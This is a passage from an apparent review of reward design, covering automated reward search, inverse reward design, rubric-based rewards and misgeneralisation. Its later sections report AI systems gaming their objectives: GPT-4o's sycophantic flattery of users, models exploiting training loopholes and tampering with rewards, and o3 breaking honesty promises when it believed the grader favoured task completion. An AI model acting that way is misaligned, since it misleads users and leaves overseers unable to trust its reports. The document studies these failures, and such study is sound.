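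The researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as search methods improve, unless the signal accounts for naturalness. They haven't tested this, but it follows from the argument about selection, since a stronger search is more likely to find the signal's flaws.

### The range of rewards a search can reach

People also determine which rewards a search can cover. In the early experiments, they did this explicitly by defining every candidate for Hungry-Thirsty as four numbers, so the search could not have found a potential-based bonus however long it ran.

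A language model can in principle write any program, but people still narrow the range, partly by choosing which variables it can use. If none of them records collisions, for example, the model can't write a reward that penalises them. Hazra and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of the simulator's variables and asked for a reward that was a sum of components. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues gave their model a list of the game's variables, and acknowledge putting effort into naming them properly and adding comments.

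The models narrow the range of rewards further by writing similar ones. All 200 rewards that the full Gran Turismo system wrote included terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91 per cent included one for smooth driving. GT Sophy's hand-written reward covers the same aspects of driving. When the researchers adjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match the best one as closely as possible, the average correlation was nearly 1, so the rewards differed mainly in their weights.

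In BIRD, too, most generated rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. BIRD also measures the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own, where 0 means that both favour the same policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On Meta-World, the methods' average distances were between 0.2 and 0.3 and rose slightly over five rounds. The search found rewards that trained better policies without getting closer to the rewards that the benchmark's designers had written.

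Narrow searches are efficient when a good reward lies within the range searched. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues changed only the weights in the final rewards from two poor runs to imitate the reward from their best run. One retrained agent improved. The other finished higher but had more collisions, so changing the weights was not enough to reproduce the best agent's driving.

### When every candidate is bad

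More seriously, the range may contain no good reward at all. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, argues this in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He is responding to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in the field, that future agents learn mainly from experience, with users' feedback shaping their rewards.

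As Byrnes understands the proposal, the agent's reward would be a weighted combination of many measurements of the world, such as a user's body mass index, a company's profits or the number of "likes" on a post. A smaller learning system would adjust the weights according to whether the user approved of the results. With 100 measurements, the system would be searching a 100-dimensional family of rewards. Byrnes calls this family a "100-dimensional snake pit" and objects that it doesn't matter how well the system chooses among the rewards if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under all of them.

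The logic is sound, and it has been proven for a small case. If the task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, no search through Markov rewards would find a valid one, because none exists.

The dispute is therefore about whether every reward function in a realistic family is bad. Byrnes argues that a capable enough agent could raise any of these measurements in ways nobody wants. For example, an agent rewarded for a user's fitness might force the user to exercise. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he adds that a penalty for misconduct applies only if something detects it, so the penalty also teaches the agent to avoid getting caught.

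The premise often seems false for present-day agents. The Gran Turismo rewards were weighted sums of ordinary measurements, and some of them produced fast agents that stayed within the limits. Byrnes accepts that designers can keep correcting their rewards by trial and error for a while, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the corrections and plan around them. His argument is about those future agents, so experiments with racing cars can't settle it.

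A designer might try to avoid this family of reward functions by making human approval the only reward. Byrnes answers that an agent could then gain more reward by pressuring or manipulating the people who give approval. He also argues that putting a more elaborate learning system inside the reward function would change how the agent games the reward but would not prevent it. Neither argument is a proof, but both leave the designer to explain why the new signal would be harder to exploit.

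The best reply is the example of human beings, since some very capable people are kind. Byrnes thinks people learn from an inborn reward function that includes pain, hunger and social feelings. Evolution produced that function through something like a search, as a commenter on his 2025 post points out. So at least one family of reward functions contains good members, and an outer search found some of them. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function for advanced AI probably exists.

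This shows that good rewards are possible, but it gives less support to the searches described here. Evolution selected for reproduction, which has produced cruelty as well as kindness. It also searched a different family of reward functions. Byrnes believes that human social rewards respond partly to what a person is thinking, so someone can feel bad about harming a friend who will never find out. The rewards in the experiments above depend on what the agent does and what happens around it. If Byrnes is right, adjusting the weights of those rewards would never produce the human kind, and people would first have to work out how to write it.

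A commenter on *Reward Function Design*, another of Byrnes's posts, proposes a family that might meet the challenge. It would make an agent value resources according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth and α sets its aversion to risk. However rich the agent becomes, u never exceeds 1, so it has little reason to gamble for enormous gains. If w is in dollars and α is 0.01, a certain $500 is worth 0.993, while a 99 per cent chance of unlimited wealth and a 1 per cent chance of nothing is worth 0.99. The agent would take the $500 rather than risk an attempt to seize everything.

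The commenter says that trainers could instil this attitude by paying the agent amounts calculated from its ordinary rewards, and that the agent could not then game the reward. The second claim is too strong, because an agent that exploits a flaw in the ordinary reward will receive the payments too. Caution about large gambles could still make such an agent less dangerous, but the idea needs testing.

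Byrnes does see a role for search. In the discussion below *Reward Function Design*, he agrees that even a good family of reward functions may have settings that nobody can predict without trial and error. People differ in the strength of their inborn drives, for example, and he thinks almost any drive causes serious problems at either extreme, so trials would have to find the range in between. He considers this very hard because the trials would take place somewhere unlike the real world. An agent might learn compassion towards the other AI systems in its test environment and remain indifferent to people.

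## Whether a reward carries over to new environments

Designers can watch an agent in only a limited number of environments before deploying it in others. In Hungry-Thirsty, 11 of the 25 expert-written rewards that were valid in the easiest layouts failed in the hardest, although only the positions of the food and water had changed.

### From experts' mistakes to distrust

Those results suggest a general argument about objectives that people write:

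1. Experts' rewards for a toy task failed in layouts where the experts had not tested them.
2. Real settings vary in many more ways than a small grid does.
3. The failures did not show in the layouts that the designers tried.
4. People should therefore put little trust in a written objective outside the conditions in which somebody has tested it.

The study only partly supports the claims about untested layouts and hidden failures, because Booth and colleagues don't report which layouts each participant saw. The program placed the food and water at random for each new agent, and 4 of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners. A participant who trained the minimum of three agents had a 30 per cent chance of never seeing such a layout, and a reward tried on only one agent had a 67 per cent chance of never being tested in one. Some of the flaws were therefore probably hidden. Other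 participants may have seen the failure without recognising it, since an agent that stays at the water because that earns the most reward looks much like one that hasn't yet found the food.

Real settings vary more than a grid, but the study can't show how much more often rewards fail as a result. Adding environments can only shrink the set of rewards that are valid in all of them, and how fast the set shrinks depends on the task. Even for Hungry-Thirsty, the estimate is based on only 25 rewards, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

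The toy task was unusually easy in one way, because its designers could know every way in which the layouts differed and were told to write one reward for all of them. Someone writing a reward for a household robot can't know every way in which homes will differ. But the study also counts a reward as failing if it is wrong in the hardest layout, while the maker of a real product might accept a reward that fails in rare and harmless cases.

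The conclusion is also too broad. The sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], is a written objective too, and it is valid in every layout, tested or not, because it rewards the outcome the designer wants. Reward functions like P23's also reward the agent for not being thirsty, which helps only if the agent then eats. The study is therefore better evidence against trusting rewards for intermediate steps than against trusting written objectives in general. Rewards for outcomes have a different weakness, because a new environment may contain an outcome the designer never considered.

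Whether a reward will work is less certain in some untested conditions than in others. For P23's reward, one test at the longest distance would have revealed more than any number of tests at short distances.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to account for what its designer overlooked. In their main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The designer checks the reward on maps that contain only these kinds of ground and doesn't consider lava. If the robot takes the reward literally, it has no reason to avoid lava when it later encounters some.

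Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It asks which intentions would have led a reasonably competent designer to write this reward for those maps. The model of the designer is

P(w | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × S)

Here w is the set of weights in the written reward, w\* is the intended set, and M is the environment that the designer had in mind. S is the average score, under the intended weights, of the behaviour that w produces in M. The number β represents how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. If β is 0, the robot treats the written reward as random and learns nothing from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, then gives the probability of each possible intention:

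P(w\* | w, M) ∝ P(w | w\*, M) × P(w\*)

P(w\*) is the robot's belief before it sees the written reward.

Suppose, for example, that half of all possible rewards lead to a route over dirt on the design map and half to a shorter route over grass, and that the written reward leads to the dirt. Suppose also that the dirt route scores 4 for every designer, while the grass route scores 2 for a designer who dislikes grass and 5 for one who doesn't mind it. With β = 1, the first designer would choose a reward that leads to the dirt with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 0.88, and the second with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁵) = 0.27. A robot that started with equal probabilities for the two kinds of designer would now calculate a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77 that its designer dislikes grass.

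The same calculation doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, whatever weight the written reward gives lava. The design map has no lava, so a designer who fears lava and one who likes it would have been equally likely to write this reward.

The robot still has to act on its uncertainty. Maximising the average over plausible rewards would not make it cautious, because this amounts to planning with a single average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible rewards and have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. Suppose that the target is worth 10, each step costs 0.1, and the robot thinks that crossing the lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10:

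| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava, 4 steps | −0.4 | 9.6 | 19.6 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| Round the lava, 8 steps | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

A robot that maximises the average crosses the lava, while one that considers the worst case goes round it.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the route that looks safest can depend on where zero reward is set. In preliminary tests, comparing each route with typical behaviour on the design map worked best. With this reference point, an uncertain robot tends to behave as it would have on that map.

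The main experiments used design maps without lava and test maps with 5 per cent lava. In one version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable weight for it. In another, two sensors agreed about every kind of ground on the design map, but one registered lava as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds did worse when the reward depended on a classifier, a program that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the others because they had to infer the intended reward from behaviour planned on the labels, which is harder than inferring it from behaviour planned on the original numbers.

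A drawback of the method is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid things that are unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer instead. They also use a simple model of designers' errors and acknowledge that real errors may be systematic. The experts' errors in Hungry-Thirsty were systematic, since many experts underestimated how rewards add up.

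Inverse reward design might still have made P23's reward work in a new layout. When the food is 3 steps away, P23's reward and the sparse reward both favour commuting, so an agent told that P23 had checked only this layout would consider both rewards plausible. At 9 steps, by the rough method used earlier, commuting earns about 0.41 per step under P23's reward and 0.24 under the sparse one, while staying at the water earns 0.45 and 0 respectively. Commuting has the better worst case, so a cautious agent considering only these two rewards would commute.

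This works only if the agent knows which layouts P23 actually checked. The instructions covered all 12, so an agent that relied on the instructions would also treat the reward as good evidence about the longest distance.

### One reward for each environment

Designers who do test in several environments face another difficulty, because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. Their method then infers a common reward by applying the model from inverse reward design to each one and multiplying the results:

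P(w\* | w₁, …, w_N) ∝ P(w\*) × P(w₁ | w\*, M₁) × … × P(w_N | w\*, M_N)

A designer can write a separate reward for each of N environments, without having to balance everything at once. For example, the designer could decide how closely a robot arm may pass a vase in one room and a person's head in another. An intended reward is plausible to the extent that it explains all N written rewards. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible rewards.

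Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online. In one study, 30 people used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods, writing separate rewards and writing one reward for all the environments. Averaged over the two studies, separate rewards had these advantages:

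- Participants spent 51.4 per cent less time on them.
- Participants' ratings for ease of use were 84.6 per cent higher.
- Regret in new environments was 69.8 per cent lower. Regret is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible score under the true reward.

Some of the improvement might have come from the inference rather than from writing the rewards separately. To check, the researchers applied similar inference to the rewards that participants had written for all the environments at once. The inference helped on the grid maps, but in both studies the separate rewards still led to significantly less regret.

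In follow-up studies on a wider range of grid maps, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7 per cent for time and 43.6 per cent for regret. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. They helped less when every map contained all five, because participants then had to weigh every terrain at once. With sets of three, seven or nine maps, the time saving was not statistically significant, although regret was still lower.

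The follow-up studies also showed that participants finished faster in environments where many different rewards produce the right behaviour. However, the rewards they wrote there led to more regret in other environments because they carried less information about the true reward. The short layouts in Hungry-Thirsty have the same drawback, since rewards that work in them can fail in the long ones.

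Participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. Combining rewards also can't supply information that is missing from every environment. If none of the maps contains lava, the inferred weight on lava remains the starting assumption, and a robot that plans with the average will not be cautious about lava.

### Searching for environments that expose mistakes

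A better choice of environments would help with both problems. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automate the choice. Their system keeps track of plausible intentions in the same way as inverse reward design. It then looks for the environment in which the designer's next answer should narrow them down most, and the designer revises the reward to work there. The system scores each candidate environment by

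information gained = H(now) − E[H(after the designer's answer)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. E is the average over the answers the designer might give.

Suppose that an agent in Hungry-Thirsty considers P23's reward and the sparse one equally likely to be what its designer intended. With the food 3 steps away, both rewards lead to commuting, so the information gain from the designer's answer is 0. At 9 steps they lead to different behaviour, so a reliable answer would identify the intended reward, a gain of 1 bit. The system would therefore propose the 9-step layout, which is the one P23 most needed to check.

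He and Dragan tested the system on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with six weighted terms in its reward. With simulated designers, the system led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing those where other cars and obstacles were closest. Designers had often already dealt with the problems in crowded scenes, even though those scenes looked difficult. One of the more revealing scenes was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

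Fourteen robotics experts then revised rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. The true reward was unknown, so the researchers counted failures on seven tests, such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards written with the system's help led to the fewest failures. In some of the scenes that the experts rated worst, the car passed all seven tests but drove badly, for instance by narrowly missing another car. Searching only for test failures would not have found those scenes.

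The experts all came from the researchers' own institution. Each round also requires a lot of planning, since with 100 plausible rewards and 100 candidate environments, the system has to solve 10,000 planning problems. A more basic limit is that the system can propose only environments available to it, so a search over the positions of cars and obstacles will never propose a flooded road. He and Dragan note that the system works best when the available environments include everything the robot will meet after release.

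### Searched rewards on a real robot

Automated reward search has the same limit, because it ranks rewards by their results in the environments used for the search. Singh and his colleagues averaged scores over many layouts, which favoured rewards that worked across that range, but the averages did not measure performance outside it.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used searched rewards to train policies entirely in simulation, then tested the policies on real robots. It extends Eureka in two ways. For safety, it instructs the language model to write rewards that encourage steady, smooth movement. It also varies the simulator's physics during training, which is called domain randomisation. A policy trained with many values of friction, weight and motor strength is less likely to fail when the real values differ from the simulator's defaults. The system first finds the range of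 each property over which an initial policy still works, and the language model then selects narrower ranges within those limits.

The main test used a four-legged robot on a 5-metre track, with a target speed of 2 metres per second:

| Reward | Physics during training | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Searched, no safety instruction | Not varied | 0 | 0 |
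| Searched, with safety instruction | Not varied | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Searched, with safety instruction | Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Searched, with safety instruction | Model-chosen ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Searched, with safety instruction | Model-chosen ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

In simulation, the reward from the search without the safety instruction produced a slightly faster robot than the reward from the search with it, at speeds of 1.83 and 1.70. But the faster robot dragged its hip and three of its feet in simulation, and in the real world it fell on its face at the starting line. Its reward covered forward speed, smooth motor commands and rotation, but not height or posture.

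A person had written the safety instruction, which gave the correct body height and mentioned the robot's orientation and joint limits. The language model turned this into a reward that multiplies five terms, whereas the human-written reward adds 12 terms. Because the five terms are multiplied, good speed can't make up for bad posture. A robot that met every other requirement but held its body 20 centimetres too low would receive only e^(−5 × 0.2), or 37 per cent, of the full reward.

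With the human-chosen ranges, the searched reward produced a speed of 1.35, barely above the 1.32 from the human-written reward. Most of the improvement came from the model's choice of ranges, and the top figure is the best of 16 results on the real robot. But the human-written reward was used with a training schedule that raised the target speed gradually, and in simulation, training with that reward made little progress without the schedule.

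In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The best of the new policies turned it nearly three times as far as the human-designed one. On average, the new policies turned it 44 per cent further but dropped it after 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. A searched reward could carry over about as well as a human-written one, but only after a person had specified for the search what would matter on the real robot.

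### A searched reward in an unfamiliar task

The robot experiments transferred a finished policy to the real world. A more direct test of a reward is to train new agents on it in an environment that the search never used. Few comparisons do this. Gao and colleagues, for example, invented two unfamiliar tasks for their simulated ant, including lying on its back, but their system wrote new rewards for them. Their experiment tested whether the search method works on new tasks, not whether a particular reward carries over to them.

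Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran the more direct test in small grid worlds. Four kinds of event could earn a bonus on top of the task reward: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing a door or opening a box. An adaptive search and a random search each tried 120 versions of the bonus on two tasks, both involving a key and a door. Metoyer then trained 20 agents on each search's chosen reward in a third task with several doors. The table shows the average success rate during training and the number of agents that had learned to solve the task reliably by the end:

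| Reward | New task | Agents that solved it | One of the search's tasks | Agents that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 46% | 4 of 20 | 35% | 8 of 20 |
| Random search | 30% | 0 of 20 | 29% | 3 of 20 |
| Hand-designed | 77% | 20 of 20 | 7% | 1 of 20 |
| Bonus for new views only | 6% | 0 of 20 | 1% | 0 of 20 |
| Task reward only | 0.4% | 0 of 20 | 0.3% | 0 of 20 |

The adaptive search's reward carried over to some extent, since agents learned far more with it than with the task reward alone. The hand-designed reward did much better, but a person had adapted it to the new task so that only picking up the key and opening the locked door counted as progress with objects. On the other task, where the hand-designed reward rewarded general events, it did much worse than either searched reward. The result is therefore stronger evidence that knowing the new task helps than that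 hand-designed rewards transfer better than searched ones.

Metoyer suggests a reason for the gap but does not test it. The adaptive search's reward function gives a bonus only for the first door an agent opens. In the new task, the agent may use up this bonus on an unimportant door before it reaches the locked one.

In a further experiment, Metoyer added a shortcut to the other task used in the search. Each event reduces a need, as eating reduces hunger, and the agent earns the total reduction as a bonus. The shortcut was a free action that set every need to zero. Using it at the start earned about 0.64, the largest total bonus possible in an episode, without any progress towards the key or the door. The average success rate during training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for agents with no bonus. The search could not select against this weakness because its environments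 didn't contain the shortcut.

Agents still had reason to solve the task, since they could use the shortcut first and earn both rewards. But the bonus no longer led them towards the key and the door. By the end of training, most had not learned to solve the task, and their choices were still fairly random.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that coincides with the rewarded one during training and keeps pursuing it in a new environment where the two differ.

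Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. The reward function was correct in both settings, because it rewarded collecting the coin wherever it was, but the agents had learned to run to the end. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this behaviour much less common.

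A designer can tell the two faults apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward in the new environment. Under P23's reward, staying at the water scores higher than commuting when the food is far away, so the reward is at fault. In CoinRun, running past the coin scores lower than collecting it, so the fault is in what the agent learned. DeepMind (2020) makes the same distinction, attributing specification gaming to a badly specified task rather than to the learning algorithm.

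The faults need different remedies. Inverse reward design helps a robot that uses its reward to plan in each new environment. The CoinRun agents did not use a reward during testing, because they were following a policy fixed during training. Describing the coin more carefully in the reward would have changed nothing, since the coin was at the end of every training level. The agents needed to train on levels where the coin was elsewhere.

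The expert study measured only mistakes in the reward. Booth and colleagues computed a new policy for every layout, so an agent could not carry a wrong goal from one layout to another. With a trained agent, the reward may be wrong and the agent may also carry a wrong goal into an unfamiliar environment, so the case for testing is stronger than the experts' mistakes alone suggest.

A single failure can also result from both an incomplete reward and poor learning. The four-legged robot fell at the starting line partly because its reward left out posture. But lying still also earns little under that reward, so the policy had not learned to handle real-world physics either. The robot walked at 1.21 metres per second once the search included the safety instruction, and at 1.66 on average once training also varied the physics.

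## Written and automatically generated objectives in language model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy and each piece of text it adds is an action. The model has already learned to imitate a huge amount of human writing, so it starts out far more competent than an untrained robot. Developers give it a prompt, score its responses and adjust it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The model usually receives a single score at the end of a response or task.

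### Four ways to specify the objective

| Form of objective | What produces the score | What people write |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | A program that runs the model's code or compares its final answer with a stored one | The problems, answers and tests |
| Rubrics | A grader model that marks the response against a list of criteria | The criteria and weights, or the instructions for a model that generates them |
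| Preference models | A model trained to predict which responses people prefer | The instructions for the people who compare responses |
| Documents of principles | Nothing directly, though the principles can guide graders and the generation of training data | The principles |

People can delegate some of this writing to a model, but as with reward search, somebody still specifies what the delegate should aim for.

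Automatic tests are the closest equivalent to a robot's task metric, and designers still shape them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three hand-written rewards for a model that looks up answers. The first gives credit only for an exact match. The second uses F1, a measure of word overlap that gives partial credit. If the stored answer is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Curie", the exact-match reward is 0 and the F1 reward is 0.67. The third combines F1 with a reward for correct formatting.

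*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares reward functions by the share of exact matches on questions held out of training, where the untrained model scored 0.092. F1 with formatting scored highest in two runs, of 180 and 230 steps. In a third run of 310 steps, F1 alone finished highest, at 0.352, and the exact-match reward improved late. These results give little basis for choosing a best reward, since the ranking may depend on chance or on when training stops.

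A document of principles works less directly. In May 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution" for its model Claude, which drew on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *An Introduction to Character Training*, an RLHF Book lecture on shaping models' personalities, describes the constitution as an input to training. The system samples principles from it while generating training data, so the document does not guarantee how the finished model will behave. Anthropic's researchers also closely checked how training each character trait changed the model's behaviour.

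### Rubrics and their weights

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. A rubric breaks the judgement of a response into criteria, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning them into a reward:

r(x, y) = w₁s(c₁, x, y) + w₂s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, c₁ to c_K are the criteria, s is the grader's score on one criterion and each w is a weight. The formula has the same structure as robotics researchers' weighted sums and can fail in the same way.

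Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 3 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance. It gives 1 point each for explaining possible causes, avoiding jargon, asking about medication and sounding sympathetic. A response that only tells the patient to call an ambulance earns 3 points, while one that does everything except that earns 4. The criteria are sensible, but training would favour the more dangerous response. Giving more than 4 points for the ambulance would reverse this ranking.

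*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tests two ways of combining criteria. Explicit aggregation uses a fixed formula, while implicit aggregation gives the grader all the criteria and lets it decide how to weigh them. Implicit aggregation can avoid a badly chosen weight, but it makes the weighing harder to inspect. Models trained with rubrics did significantly better than those trained on a grader's overall rating, and at least as well as those trained on rewards based on a reference answer. The paper leaves learned weights, and weights that change during training, to future work.

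The survey also explains rubric gaming as overfitting to a single brittle estimate of what people wanted. In its account, general principles allow a range of plausible rubrics for a prompt, but a developer normally picks one, which the model then exploits. Inverse reward design is based on the same idea. Scoring each response with several plausible rubrics might expose a response that satisfies only one of them, though it would not help if all the rubrics left out the same thing.

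### Generated rubrics against human ones

A fair comparison needs a yardstick that favours neither the human authors nor the generator, and researchers have used very different ones.

*Writer-R1* (2026) measures how much a rubric helps a model to revise its writing. The researchers had a language model produce 19,000 pairs of prompts and rubrics, then trained a small model, RubricGen-4B, to write rubrics for new requests. Three versions of the DeepSeek model revised their responses using either these rubrics or ones curated by people. The table shows the overall scores of the revised responses, with the last two human figures calculated from the published differences:

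| Model revising its response | Human-curated rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.838 | 0.864 |

The generated rubrics did at least as well overall, although they lowered the length score on the last model. But a rubric that helps a model revise a response once may still make a poor reward, because training gives the model many chances to find the criteria it can satisfy easily.

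*RubricRAG* (2026) instead treats human rubrics as the standard and measures how closely generated ones resemble them in wording and meaning, using health questions and research tasks. Models captured some of the general intent but missed fine distinctions and clinically grounded criteria. Showing a model a few examples helped only modestly. Retrieving rubrics for similar questions helped more, as did training the generator directly on human rubrics. Letting the model reason at length before writing the rubric tended to make the result less like the human ones.

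Both results can be right. Eureka's best rewards often looked unlike the experts' and still scored higher, so low resemblance to a human rubric does not prove that a generated rubric is bad. Scoring rubrics by resemblance also means that no generated rubric could ever beat a human one. In medicine, though, the missing criteria may matter a great deal, and a general score for writing quality might not reflect their absence.

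*Autorubric* (2026) used expert-written rubrics as the reward for training a small model. The model made five passes through 402 prompts, which had an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each. Its average score on those prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell. A model that had learned to game the rubric would normally keep gaining points, so the fall looks more like unstable training than rubric gaming.

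The researchers tested ten saved versions of the model on 81 held-out prompts and reported the best one, which was saved halfway through training. They acknowledge that picking the best of ten makes the result look better. They also had a different grader score new responses, to check whether the improvement depends on the grader used in training. This check is useful because a reward can work well with only one grader, just as it can work well for only one learner.

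### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how experienced developers got an objective wrong.

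OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data.

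Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

Harmless additions to a reward function can combine badly. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while two newer signals each score the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9.

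| Weights | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Main signal 0.7, one new signal 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Main signal 0.4, both new signals 0.3 each | 0.68 | 0.74 |

A developer who tested either new signal alone would find that honesty still won. The order reverses only when both are present.

OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. No evaluation used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

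The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the metrics look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for interested users and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes address the failure OpenAI had found, but its account includes no evidence about how well they would catch a different one.

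The episode complicates the finding that people judge behaviour better than they write rewards. Both the users and the expert testers judged finished behaviour, and they disagreed. A user who presses thumbs-up rates one answer, usually without knowing how the model treats other people or how its advice turns out. The testers were looking for a general pattern and judged the model more accurately, but they had no measurement that would outweigh the users' approval.

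### When a learned habit spreads

An error like this would matter less if its effects stayed within the prompts that rewarded it. Several studies suggest that they can spread.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments that each contain a loophole. In one, the reward measures a proxy for the goal, and in another the model can tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loophole without being told to. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that such strategies can carry over to new tasks, help models discover other exploits faster, and pass to a second model trained on the first one's output.

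In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, their term for specification gaming, in production training and reported a broader effect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, summarise this and related work as showing that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. The proposed reason is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

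A partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly permits the exploit. A model that uses the exploit then no longer violates its instructions, which narrows the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour. Højmark and colleagues note that this can still lead to unwanted generalisation.

Their own experiments, carried out by Apollo Research and OpenAI, look for the underlying goal. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it represents its grader as rewarding. During training, such a model can be indistinguishable from one that does what its developers intend, because the grader normally rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers proceed as follows:

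1. They write two sets of synthetic documents. One describes a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and developers who value honesty. The other reverses these preferences.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies absorb opposite information about the grader.
3. They give both copies the same task and measure the difference in behaviour.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise that it is being tested and either disbelieve the statement or behave as the testers seem to want.

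The researchers applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader favours completion | Promise broken when the grader favours honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
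| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version usually did what it had learned the grader would reward, even when the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Its rate of broken promises was already close to 87 per cent before it saw any documents, so its honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether the grader would reward it.

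Later versions of the model might have absorbed the documents better, so the researchers also ran a control. On 14 coding tests, they set the grader's preferences on trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks, against those of users or developers. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, but its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

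Training a model to cheat also increased its shift towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and 86 points in a version trained to game its tests.

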